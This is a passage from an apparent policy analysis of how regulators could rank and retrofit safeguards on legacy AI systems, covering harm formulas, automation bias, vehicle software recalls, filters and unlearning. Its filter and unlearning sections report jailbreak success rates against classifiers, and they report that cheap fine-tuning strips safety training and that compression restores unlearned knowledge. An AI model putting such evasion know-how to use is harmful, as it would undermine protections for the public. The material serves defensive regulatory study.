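Both bridges score 10 for vulnerability, so the whole difference in rank comes from the stronger shaking expected at the concrete bridge, although Buckle and colleagues take the result to show that the concrete bridge is more vulnerable. The scores for that bridge's columns and abutments added up to 12, but vulnerability is capped at 10.

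The rank doesn't account for a bridge's importance, so engineers adjust the order for that, as well as for alternative routes, remaining service life and any other repairs the bridge needs. The manual writes this as *P* = *f*(*R*, importance, other factors), where *P* is the priority index, but it gives no formula for *f*. Engineers instead reorder the list by judgment, because a single number will rarely capture all these factors. Here the concrete bridge would probably move further ahead, since it carries more than three times the traffic. Engineers examine each bridge in detail before spending money on it, because the quick scores are deliberately conservative.

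An alternative route should lower a bridge's priority only if the route would survive the same earthquake. Traffic may be able to bypass a damaged flyover by using the access ramps next to it, but strong shaking could damage the ramps too. A second river crossing several miles away means a longer detour, but it is more likely to stay open.

The weakest bridge is also not always the best one to fix first. If three weak bridges are on one road with no detour, strengthening only the weakest does little good, because the road still closes if either of the others fails. If two bridges offer alternative routes, strengthening the sounder one may be better, because it probably costs less and keeps at least one route open. The hospital in CERRE's example resembles the road with three bridges, because its ward alarm relies on another vendor's risk scores, and improving the alarm achieves little if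 those scores are wrong.

### A formula for AI systems

The bridge scores are rough grades. A bridge that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as vulnerable as one that scores 4, so multiplying the scores produces an order but not an amount of harm. An AI system makes many separate decisions, which lets a regulator count failures and use real quantities instead:

yearly harm = *N* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *r*).

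*N* is the number of decisions a year, and *p* is the share of them in which the system fails seriously without the new safeguard. *p* corresponds to the bridge's vulnerability. *h* is the average harm per failure in euros. *r* is redundancy, the share of failures that an independent backup catches before harm occurs, and corresponds to the alternative routes.

The next table applies the formula to four hypothetical legacy systems. The hospital alert warns staff that a patient is deteriorating, and the fraud flag selects benefit claims for investigation.

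| System | *N* | *p* | *h* | *r* | Yearly harm without backup | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-fraud flag | 100,000 | 2% | €2,000 | 0.1 | €4.0m | €3.6m |
| Hospital alert | 50,000 | 0.2% | €100,000 | 0.9 | €10.0m | €1.0m |
| Hiring ranker | 200,000 | 1% | €500 | 0.2 | €1.0m | €0.8m |
| Shop chatbot | 5 million | 0.01% | €100 | 0 | €0.05m | €0.05m |

The fraud flag comes first. The chatbot makes about 14 times as many decisions as the other three systems combined, but it comes last because its failures are rare and do little harm.

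The hospital alert's rank depends almost entirely on redundancy. Without any backup, its yearly harm would be €10 million and it would rank first. It would also rank first if staff caught 60% of its failures instead of 90%, with yearly harm of €4 million. The two systems change places at *r* = 0.64, so the regulator mainly needs to find out whether staff catch more than about two-thirds of the alert's failures.

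Yearly figures can mislead when systems have very different remaining service lives. If the benefits agency plans to retire its fraud flag in six months, the flag will do only another €1.8 million of harm, while a hospital alert that stays in use for ten years will do €10 million. Similarly, Buckle and colleagues say that spending a large sum on a bridge with few years left is rarely wise, but that a severe weakness may be a reason to close it early.

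The formula can also show whether an exemption protects the wrong systems. Suppose the benefits agency is a public authority and the hospital is private, so the AI Act sets an end date only for the fraud flag's exemption. The flag would do about €9.6 million of harm between December 2027, when the duties start for new systems of its kind, and August 2030, when its exemption ends. If hospital staff catch only 60% of failures, the alert would do as much harm in less than two and a half years and could then continue indefinitely. In this example, the exemption leaves the most harmful system alone only if staff catch fewer failures than the hospital believes.

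### How well people catch AI errors

Human review is the usual backup for AI decisions. In hiring, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024, according to a survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). But people tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States, who chose three of five candidates for interview in each of four rounds. Two of the qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90% of the time, and they favoured non-white candidates about as often when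 it recommended only non-white candidates for those jobs. With milder biases, based on those of real language models, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly.

Across the extreme conditions, participants went against the AI's preference only about 9% to 15% of the time, which makes the hiring ranker's redundancy of 0.2 look slightly too high. However, the participants were not recruiters, and they had only four minutes per round. The four qualified candidates were also about equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing worse candidates. A real recruiter might notice if the tool rejected someone outstanding, but would have the same difficulty spotting a bias that shows only across hundreds of applicants.

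Professionals did not do much better in an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Although the researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, they were as likely to follow its advice as the group with the fairer AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not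 enough to prevent discrimination.

The formula leaves out the harm reviewers may do by overturning a system's correct decisions. In the same experiment, the fairer AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. If a hospital's doctors catch 60 missed emergencies a year but dismiss 20 correct alarms, the regulator should count the 20 dismissed alarms as harm.

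*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the experiment with the most worrying figures in medicine, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If the hospital alert's reviewers did no better than these radiologists, the alert's yearly harm would be about €5.5 million with very experienced staff and €8 million with inexperienced ones. Rating a mammogram is not the same as responding to an alarm, and not every wrong rating harms a patient, so these figures only suggest how far redundancy might fall below 0.9.

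Training does not fully protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level reached without AI. A clinician who can spot an error unaided may therefore miss it after seeing the system's answer.

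There is also good evidence that experts can catch an AI's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial where 6.5% of a medical AI's responses contained clinically significant false statements. The cardiologists overseeing the AI identified most of these statements, and the cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work.

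High redundancy is therefore plausible where specialists have the time and the means to check an answer. In an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took extra work. The regulator should expect a nurse, who can check an alarm by looking at the patient, to catch more errors than a recruiter, who may have to read 200 applications to check a ranking.

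But the nurse can check only the alarms that sound. If none sounds while a patient deteriorates, nothing prompts anyone to look. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its experiment could not measure this kind of error, because participants always saw the AI's judgment after making their own. For systems that issue warnings, the regulator should estimate redundancy separately for false alarms and missed cases. An overall figure of 0.9 could mean that staff dismiss almost every false alarm but fail to catch most of the cases the system misses.

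Reviewers also need the power to act. The EU's data protection supervisor says people often wrongly assume that human operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system (EDPS, 2025). If a benefits officer can accept a fraud flag with one click but needs a manager's signature to reject it, redundancy may be close to zero, however skilled the officer is.

Regulators can measure redundancy with a fairly simple test. A hospital could give staff 100 past cases in which the alert failed, mixed with ordinary cases in a simulated shift, and count how many failures they catch. If they catch 90, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, and the alert still ranks below the fraud flag. If they catch 60, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%, so the yearly harm could be between about €3 million and €5 million and the ranking remains uncertain. Staff may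 be more attentive in a test than on a normal night shift, so the result is likely to be an upper limit on how many failures they catch in practice.

Until a deployer has run such a test, the regulator should assume that redundancy is low. The bridge engineers are similarly cautious in their first ranking, and the assumption gives deployers a reason to run the test. Some well-supervised systems will rank too high for a while, but that is better than overlooking a dangerous one.

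### When accuracy falls after launch

A legacy system's documented failure rate is often several years old. The data the system receives may have changed since then, and so may the people it assesses, as with the credit-scoring model trained on borrowers from 2024. If the hiring ranker's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, its yearly harm rises from €0.8 million to €4 million and it ranks above the fraud flag.

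Reviewers may not notice the decline, because they learned to trust the system when it worked well. Dratsch and colleagues created this situation with a simulated AI that was right about the first 10 mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A redundancy test in a system's first year is therefore weak evidence of how well staff will catch its errors in its sixth.

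Reviewers can also gradually lose the skill they need to check a system. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns of this risk in diagnostic AI and argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI handles more of the work, because pathologists need that expertise to oversee the AI.

Small changes in failure rate and redundancy can together greatly increase harm. If the hospital alert's failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3% while redundancy falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the yearly harm triples from €1 million to €3 million.

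How soon anyone discovers a loss of accuracy depends on the system. A hospital eventually learns which patients deteriorated and can compare them with the system's alerts, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. For systems like those that rank job applicants, the regulator should ask for new tests on recent cases, because a lack of complaints is not evidence that the system is still accurate. It should rank the system higher if the provider can supply only results from before launch.

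### When many systems share one model

A backup counts fully only if it fails independently of the main system. Suppose the hospital's redundancy of 0.9 comes from two backups. Nurses catch 60% of the alert's failures, and a second program catches 75% of those the nurses miss, so together they miss 10%. But if the second program runs on the same underlying model as the alert, it may fail on the same patients. In the worst case, redundancy drops to 0.6, the yearly harm rises to €4 million and the alert moves to the top of the list.

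*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that when one AI system evaluates another, the two may make correlated errors. This can happen even if the systems come from different vendors, because both vendors can build on the same general-purpose model. Two different models may also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. The best check is to run both systems on the same cases and count how often the second catches the first's errors.

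Each failure can also do more harm when several systems share a model. The hiring ranker's figure of €500 per failure is based on the assumption that a wrongly rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. If most large employers in her industry use tools built on the same model, they may all reject her because of the same error, and she could lose months of income.

Scoring each product separately can hide the harm caused by a model that many products share. Suppose 50 small hiring tools run on one model, and a fault in that model causes €0.1 million of harm a year through each of them. Every tool would rank far below the fraud flag, although the fault causes €5 million of harm a year in total. The regulator should therefore also rank models, counting only the harm that comes from the model itself.

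The formula also gives the same result for 100 failures spread over a year as for 100 failures in one afternoon. Nurses who could catch most of the hospital alert's failures at two a week would have little chance of doing so if a faulty update caused them all at once. Where a single update reaches every customer, the regulator should ask how well the backup would work both on average and on the worst day.

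### What the score leaves out

The figures in the table look more precise than any real estimates would be. If the fraud flag's failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, its yearly harm is between €1.8 million and €7.2 million. If the hospital alert's redundancy could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95, its yearly harm is between €0.5 million and €4 million. These ranges overlap, so the regulator cannot be sure which system does more harm. The chatbot remains last on any reasonable assumptions. Publishing ranges would show which parts of the ranking are reliable and which measurements would be most useful.

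The companies that supply the figures have an interest in the result. A vendor could define a "serious" failure narrowly, or measure redundancy in a test that uses its client's best staff. The regulator should set the definitions and assign similar systems the same harm per failure, so that a company cannot improve its place on the list by understating the harm its failures cause.

Even scores assigned honestly reflect only known weaknesses, as California's engineers found when strengthening bridges against earthquakes. After 1971 they concentrated on expansion joints, and some believed that this would prevent most bridge failures at low cost. In 1989 the Cypress Viaduct in Oakland collapsed because its column joints failed, although its expansion joints already had the new restraints. The state then gave priority to bridges with single-column piers, but in the 1994 Northridge earthquake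 many bridges with multi-column piers collapsed or suffered severe damage.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. A ranking based on wrong or biased answers would miss a shop chatbot that has since gained access to customers' accounts and that an outsider could trick into revealing account details. It would be sensible to choose perhaps a tenth of inspections at random, to give the regulator some chance of finding problems that its formula misses.

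Violations of rights are hard to price. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the well-paid jobs paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year and the low-paid ones $30,000 to $35,000. If a regulator valued a discriminatory rejection by the income the applicant lost, discrimination against a would-be manager would count as three to four times worse than the same discrimination against a would-be cleaner, a distinction the law does not make. An average can also hide who suffers. After a wrongful fraud investigation, most families might lose a few hundred euros while a few lose their homes.

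A regulator that refuses to put a price on rights violations still has to weigh them against other harms. If it has ten inspectors and investigates the fraud flag before the hospital alert, it has implicitly decided how bad a wrongful accusation is compared with a missed emergency. Stating a price at least lets people object to it. A reasonable compromise is to keep rights out of the euro total and give them their own rule, such as inspecting any system where there is credible evidence of unlawful discrimination, whatever its score. Human review should count for little as a safeguard under that rule, because in interviews after the Commission's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

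The formula is least useful for rare catastrophes involving general-purpose models, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. If the harm would be €10 billion, a yearly probability of one in a million gives an expected harm of €10,000 and ranks the model below the shop chatbot, while a probability of one in a thousand gives €10 million and ranks it first. Past experience cannot show which probability is right, because even ten years without such an event would be statistically compatible with a yearly probability of up to about 26%.

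Bridge engineers also plan for rare disasters, but they know much more about them. Buckle and colleagues can design for the shaking expected once in 1,000 years because geologists have mapped active faults and estimated how often they move. Nobody has comparable estimates for the misuse of AI. Attackers can also choose which model to use. If one provider adds a safeguard, they may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so the probability that any one model is misused depends on how well the others are protected.

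### Ranking by severity or capability first

Another option is to sort systems by the worst harm they could plausibly do, which avoids estimating probabilities. The first group might contain systems whose failure could kill people or wrongly imprison them, the second systems whose failure could make people lose their income or home, and the third everything else. The hospital alert would then come before the fraud flag even with redundancy of 0.9, although its estimated yearly harm is less than a third as large.

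The best argument for ranking systems by severity is that some harm, such as a patient's death, is irreversible, whereas an agency can repay wrongly stopped benefits with interest. Severity is also easier to judge than a failure rate and harder for companies to manipulate. But a severity ranking ignores how many people a system affects and how well its backups work. Inspectors following it could check a rarely used, closely supervised surgical tool while a fraud detection system wrongly flags 1,800 people a year.

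For general-purpose models, the regulator can use a capability threshold instead. For example, any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon would get top priority, however unlikely that use is, because testers can measure what a model is able to do but not how many people will try to abuse it. The AI Act already uses a cruder threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This figure is easy to check but only loosely related to what the model can do.

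Capability tests can miss an ability that a determined user later discovers, and a model just below the threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. A legacy model can also become more capable when someone connects it to better tools, even if the model itself stays the same. The regulator would therefore have to repeat the tests, and should not rank a model permanently on its result at release.

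An AI regulator could combine the two approaches as engineers do in the bridge method, using categories first and scores second. It could put models above a capability threshold and systems with credible evidence of serious rights violations in a first group, and rank the remaining systems by yearly harm. Within the first group, it could look first at the models with the most users and the fewest safeguards. The regulator would then use the formula only where failures are frequent enough to count, since elsewhere the result would be little more than a guess.

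Sorting systems into groups works only if the first group stays small. The US "high-impact" label covers hundreds of uses, so inspectors cannot rely on it alone to decide which systems to visit first. If a regulator's first group grows that large, the regulator will still have to rank the systems in it by the number of people affected, the failure rate and the available backups.

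## Which safeguards can be added to a deployed system

A regulator can act on its ranking only where someone can still change the highest-ranked systems. A bank can start logging its credit model's decisions within weeks, but nobody can recover training data details that the developers never wrote down.

How hard a safeguard is to add depends mostly on how deeply it changes the system. Logs, access limits, human review and filters can be added without changing the model. Further training and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so only someone who holds the weights can do either. Documentation duties concern the system's past, which an update cannot change. The times in the table are rough estimates that include testing.

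| Safeguard | Who can add it | Likely time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider, or a deployer that controls what goes in and out | Days to weeks | Privacy, if the log holds personal data |
| Access limits | Provider or deployer | Days | Useful work that depended on the access |
| Human review | Deployer | Weeks to months | Speed, and some correct decisions that reviewers overturn |
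| Filters on inputs and outputs | Provider, or a deployer that can intercept requests | Weeks to months | Harmless requests that the filter blocks |
| Further training | Whoever holds the weights | Weeks to months | Unrelated abilities and connected systems |
| Unlearning | Whoever holds the weights | Weeks to months | Related knowledge that users need |
| Records of data and design | The original developer | Months if the files survive, otherwise never | Nothing in the system, but the account may be wrong |

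### Safeguards around the model

Logging should usually come first, even though it prevents no harm by itself, because a regulator needs it to estimate how often a system fails. A useful log for a hiring tool records each applicant's data, the score, the software version and the recruiter's decision. Most of this evidence is lost if the employer doesn't record it at the time. Because the log contains personal data, the employer has to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

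Access limits are often quicker to add than other safeguards. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff rank job candidates by hand, but they may use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some may use it to compare candidates. It is unclear whether this counts as a high-risk use. The company's IT department could resolve the uncertainty in a day by blocking the assistant's access to job applications.

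Staff would then lose the summaries, and some might paste CVs into a private account on another service unless the company offered a supervised alternative. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

Limits on what an assistant can do matter more once it can act on its own. CERRE warns that if the provider adds the ability to plan and use outside tools, the assistant may take part in high-risk activities that nobody deployed it for. The deployer could, for example, let it read applications but remove its permission to send rejections.

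Human review is the most widely available retrofit, because a deployer can add it without the vendor's help. The main constraint is staff time. Spending three minutes on each of the hiring ranker's 200,000 applicants would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time jobs. Reviewing only the 15% of applicants closest to the shortlist threshold would take 1,500 hours, but it would miss anyone the ranker had wrongly placed near the bottom.

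### What filters can stop

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. Some of the best measurements come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters the company built against universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

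In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% with the filters in place. The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen user conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The filters also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

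With a success rate of 4.4% per attempt, a persistent attacker still has a good chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts were independent, the chance would be 59% after 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why a provider should also suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters.

The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) works in two stages. A simple detector called a linear probe monitors every exchange by reading the model's internal activity as it generates text. Suspicious exchanges go to a second filter, which Anthropic made from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers found about one high-risk weakness per 198,000 queries. They found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

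The newer system refused only 0.05% of real queries, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If that generation had the same 23.7% overhead as the 2025 filters, the newer system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Computing overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a hosted model unfiltered.

Even a low refusal rate affects many people when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 dangerous ones, and its filters stop 95 of the dangerous ones. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, it would turn away 400 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stopped, compared with about 53 at a rate of 0.05%. The two published rates are not strictly comparable, since the 2025 figure counts additional refusals in conversations and the 2026 figure counts all refused queries, but the improvement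 is large either way.

Not everyone can install both kinds of filter. A bank that rents a model over the internet can put its own filter in front of it but cannot add a probe, because the bank has no access to the model's internal activity. Only the provider, or someone running a downloaded copy, can add one.

Filters also work much better on faults that are visible in a single output. They can catch instructions for making a weapon, but they would miss a hiring tool's tendency to rank women slightly too low, because each shortlist looks reasonable on its own. For scoring systems, the regulator will usually need to ask for changes to the model or to how staff use its scores.

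### Changing the model itself

Further training can correct a model that gives dangerous medical advice or scores one group too harshly. The provider trains it on examples of better answers, or on more representative data, and then tests it again. These tests should cover everything the system already did well, since training that makes a model more cautious about drug doses may also make it refuse ordinary questions from nurses. In a hospital with connected systems, the deployer also has to check how the new outputs affect the other programs. It is sensible to release the new version to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready, unless the old one is dangerous enough to need immediate withdrawal.

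Safeguards that a provider trains into a model are also easy to remove. Gomes cites research in which a small amount of further training removed them quickly and cheaply, both from a downloadable model and from a hosted one that customers could customise. A provider that sells customisation should therefore test the customised versions or keep its filters around them, because adding safeguards to the standard version may not protect the others.

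Unlearning seems better suited to dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, because a model cannot reveal what it no longer knows. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted. They then asked the models about other targeted facts, which could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so unlearning had apparently left most of the knowledge in place.

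Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result the same year without any retraining. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general usefulness, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% once the researchers compressed them. People routinely compress models to run them on ordinary computers, so a user could undo the unlearning by accident.

Both experiments used unlearning methods that were current in 2024, and the effects of newer methods may last longer. Their results also matter less for a hosted model, because its users cannot compress it and can retrain it only if the provider lets them. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable addition to filters on a hosted model. For a model that people can download, a regulator should accept a provider's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge only if the provider has tested whether retraining or compression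 brings it back.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and fixed their Autopilot system with a remote software update. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating Autopilot crashes since August 2021. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), foreseeable driver misuse apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. *EA22002 Close Resume*, which ended the original investigation, concludes that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

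NHTSA began raising its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later. Tesla conceded in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but it also said it disagreed with the regulator's findings, as Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy.

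| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers could cancel the steering by accident and not notice, because cruise control stayed on | An optional setting that cancels both together, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as stop signs, on other roads |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
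| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

These changes were all attempts to make drivers supervise Autopilot properly. None of them made it better at detecting obstacles, so the recall was mainly a retrofit of human oversight.

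The update reached most cars quickly, at a pace few recalls that require a garage visit could match. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars, or 90%, as remedied for the first quarter of 2024. The share had risen to 98.8% by the end of 2025, which left 23,728 cars without a recorded remedy two years after the recall.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. The regulator's engineers also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

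The setting meant to prevent accidental cancellation was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it. It had also issued separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them.

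This evidence casts doubt on the remedy but doesn't show that it failed. Twenty crashes could be fewer than the same cars would have had without the update, and nobody can tell without knowing how far they drove. The test with a covered camera is weak evidence about drivers who were in clear view of the camera. The clearest weakness is the optional setting, which could not help anyone who never switched it on.

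In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to settle the question, including weekly mileage with Autopilot on (separately for cars with and without the update), the numbers of warnings and suspensions, and the number of cars with the optional setting switched on. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA had apparently published no conclusion. An AI regulator should agree on such measurements with the provider before a retrofit begins, while unmodified systems are still available for comparison.

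A retrofit's effect depends on three quantities:

share of harm prevented = reach × use × effectiveness.

Reach is the share of systems that receive the safeguard, use is the share of those in which it stays on, and effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents where it is on. Suppose an optional safeguard reaches 99% of systems, 20% of users switch it on, and it prevents half the harm where it is on. It then prevents about 10% of the total harm. If it were on by default and 95% of users left it on, it would prevent about 47%.

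For Tesla, public information shows how many cars the safeguard reached but not how well it works, and there may be a low limit to how effective it can be. The engineer Missy Cummings, who has advised NHTSA, argued in Fortune (2024) that people have little left to do once a car takes over the steering, so many rely on it too much and stop concentrating. A camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

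### When an update reaches every vehicle

After its driverless taxis passed stopped school buses, Waymo updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed a recall. The update did not depend on attentive drivers or optional settings, yet most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after 17 November. On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into why.

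Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, later updates may have fixed a problem that the first one did not. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it. Some of the increase after November may also have occurred because schools were paying closer attention. A regulator should therefore keep a system on its list until tests or incident data show an improvement, even after the provider has updated every copy.

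That caution matters less when the harm is small. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move their Teslas around car parks by phone, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The investigation covered about 2.59 million vehicles, but the incidents were mostly slow collisions with parked cars, gates and garage doors, with no reported injuries. Tesla had issued several remote fixes. NHTSA did not rule out a defect but decided further action was not worthwhile for now.

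Remote updates also cannot add missing hardware. From mid-2021, Tesla moved to driver assistance that uses cameras without radar. NHTSA is examining whether its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, fails to detect when glare or dust blinds the cameras. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). Tesla's analysis found that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. Such software can warn the driver sooner or limit when the system operates.

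### Models and devices that providers cannot update

The provider of an open-weight model, which people can download, can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. Some users will keep the old version because it refuses less.

The regulator can still impose requirements on businesses that use a downloaded model. A company that runs one in its hiring tool can add logs, filters and human review, just as it could with a hosted model, and can replace the model if the provider releases a better one. Gomes adds that the EU's revised product liability law gives companies that deploy modified models a financial reason to be careful. The law offers little protection against a private user who wants to cause harm.

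The rules for general-purpose models are little help here. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Gomes objects that removing a model's safeguards takes a negligible fraction of that. He is right that the threshold misses such changes, but a lower one would burden people who make thousands of harmless modifications and still not stop someone who ignores the law.

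One proposal is to build controls into the computer chips that run the models, so that a chip could record or limit certain uses. This might work for future hardware, but chips already in service lack these controls, so they are a legacy problem too. For a dangerous model already on people's computers, the best available safeguards are probably outside AI. If the concern is biological weapons, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders.

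Devices without an internet connection are easier to update, because someone can visit them. A technician can update an isolated medical scanner at its next service, and the hospital can restrict its use until then. Connecting the scanner to a network would make later updates faster but expose it to attackers. However, updating a device in person does not guarantee a repair. Ford recalled some Maverick pickups because the rear-view camera could freeze, and dealers updated the software. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2026 after five owners complained that the image still froze.

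A provider that has closed is often a worse problem than a missing connection. In 2024, US regulators began investigating Enel X Way, the maker of JuiceBox car chargers, after at least six complaints, including two about serious fires. The company had announced that it was closing. When an AI provider closes, its cloud service will usually stop, which ends the risk but may leave a hospital without a tool it depends on. Software on the customer's own computers keeps running, and there may be nobody who can correct it.

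A deployer can add human review, put a filter around the system or narrow its use. If the deployer has the weights, it can also hire another company to retrain the model. Deployers should therefore ask for a contract under which a third party holds the weights, code and test data and releases them if the provider fails. If there is no such contract and review cannot make a dangerous system acceptable, the deployer should withdraw the system.

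Technical obstacles explain only some of the danger in legacy systems. A highly capable downloaded model may be both dangerous and impossible to correct. But a private bank can usually change a credit-scoring system that runs on its own computers. If it doesn't, that is probably because the exemption allows it to leave the system unchanged.

### Records that nobody kept

The AI Act requires providers of new high-risk systems to document where their training data came from, how they prepared it and which design choices they made. A vendor that built a hiring tool in 2021 may have deleted the data, and the engineers who chose it may have left. The vendor can still write a new manual and measure the tool's error rates, but it cannot document decisions that nobody recorded at the time.

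New tests can replace some missing documentation. If a check of the training data is meant to prevent bias against older applicants, an inspector can test directly whether the tool ranks them below equally qualified younger ones. The test is arguably better evidence than a document about the data. It works less well for small groups, because there may be too few cases to measure a difference, and it cannot show whether the vendor obtained people's personal data lawfully.

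A vendor under pressure to comply could write a convincing account of choices it no longer remembers. The regulator should ask it to separate original records from later reconstructions, and to name the files and people each reconstruction relies on. Admitting a gap is more useful than inventing an explanation, because the inspector then knows where to test.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not require providers of legacy general-purpose models to retrain them or make them unlearn anything where the providers cannot redo past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify these cases in their copyright policy and their summary of the training content.

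This concession is reasonable, since retraining a model that is about to be retired would often achieve little. But it favours providers that kept poor records, and the phrase "disproportionate burden" leaves them room to exaggerate. The Commission's AI Office should at least ask where a provider searched and whom it questioned. The concession also covers only the past, so providers of the most capable models must still assess and reduce serious risks, which they can do with new tests and filters.

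The guidelines do not cover high-risk systems, so a city council whose hiring tool must comply by August 2030 cannot rely on them if the vendor has lost its training records. The council may have to replace the tool even if it performs well. It should ask the vendor for the records now, because buying a replacement can take years.

### Choosing a retrofit or a substitute

For each requirement, the regulator should first find out who controls the part that has to change. The substitutes in the table can reduce the risk when the usual retrofit is impossible, but they may not satisfy the law. If the law requires the original safeguard, the only options left are to replace the system or stop using it.

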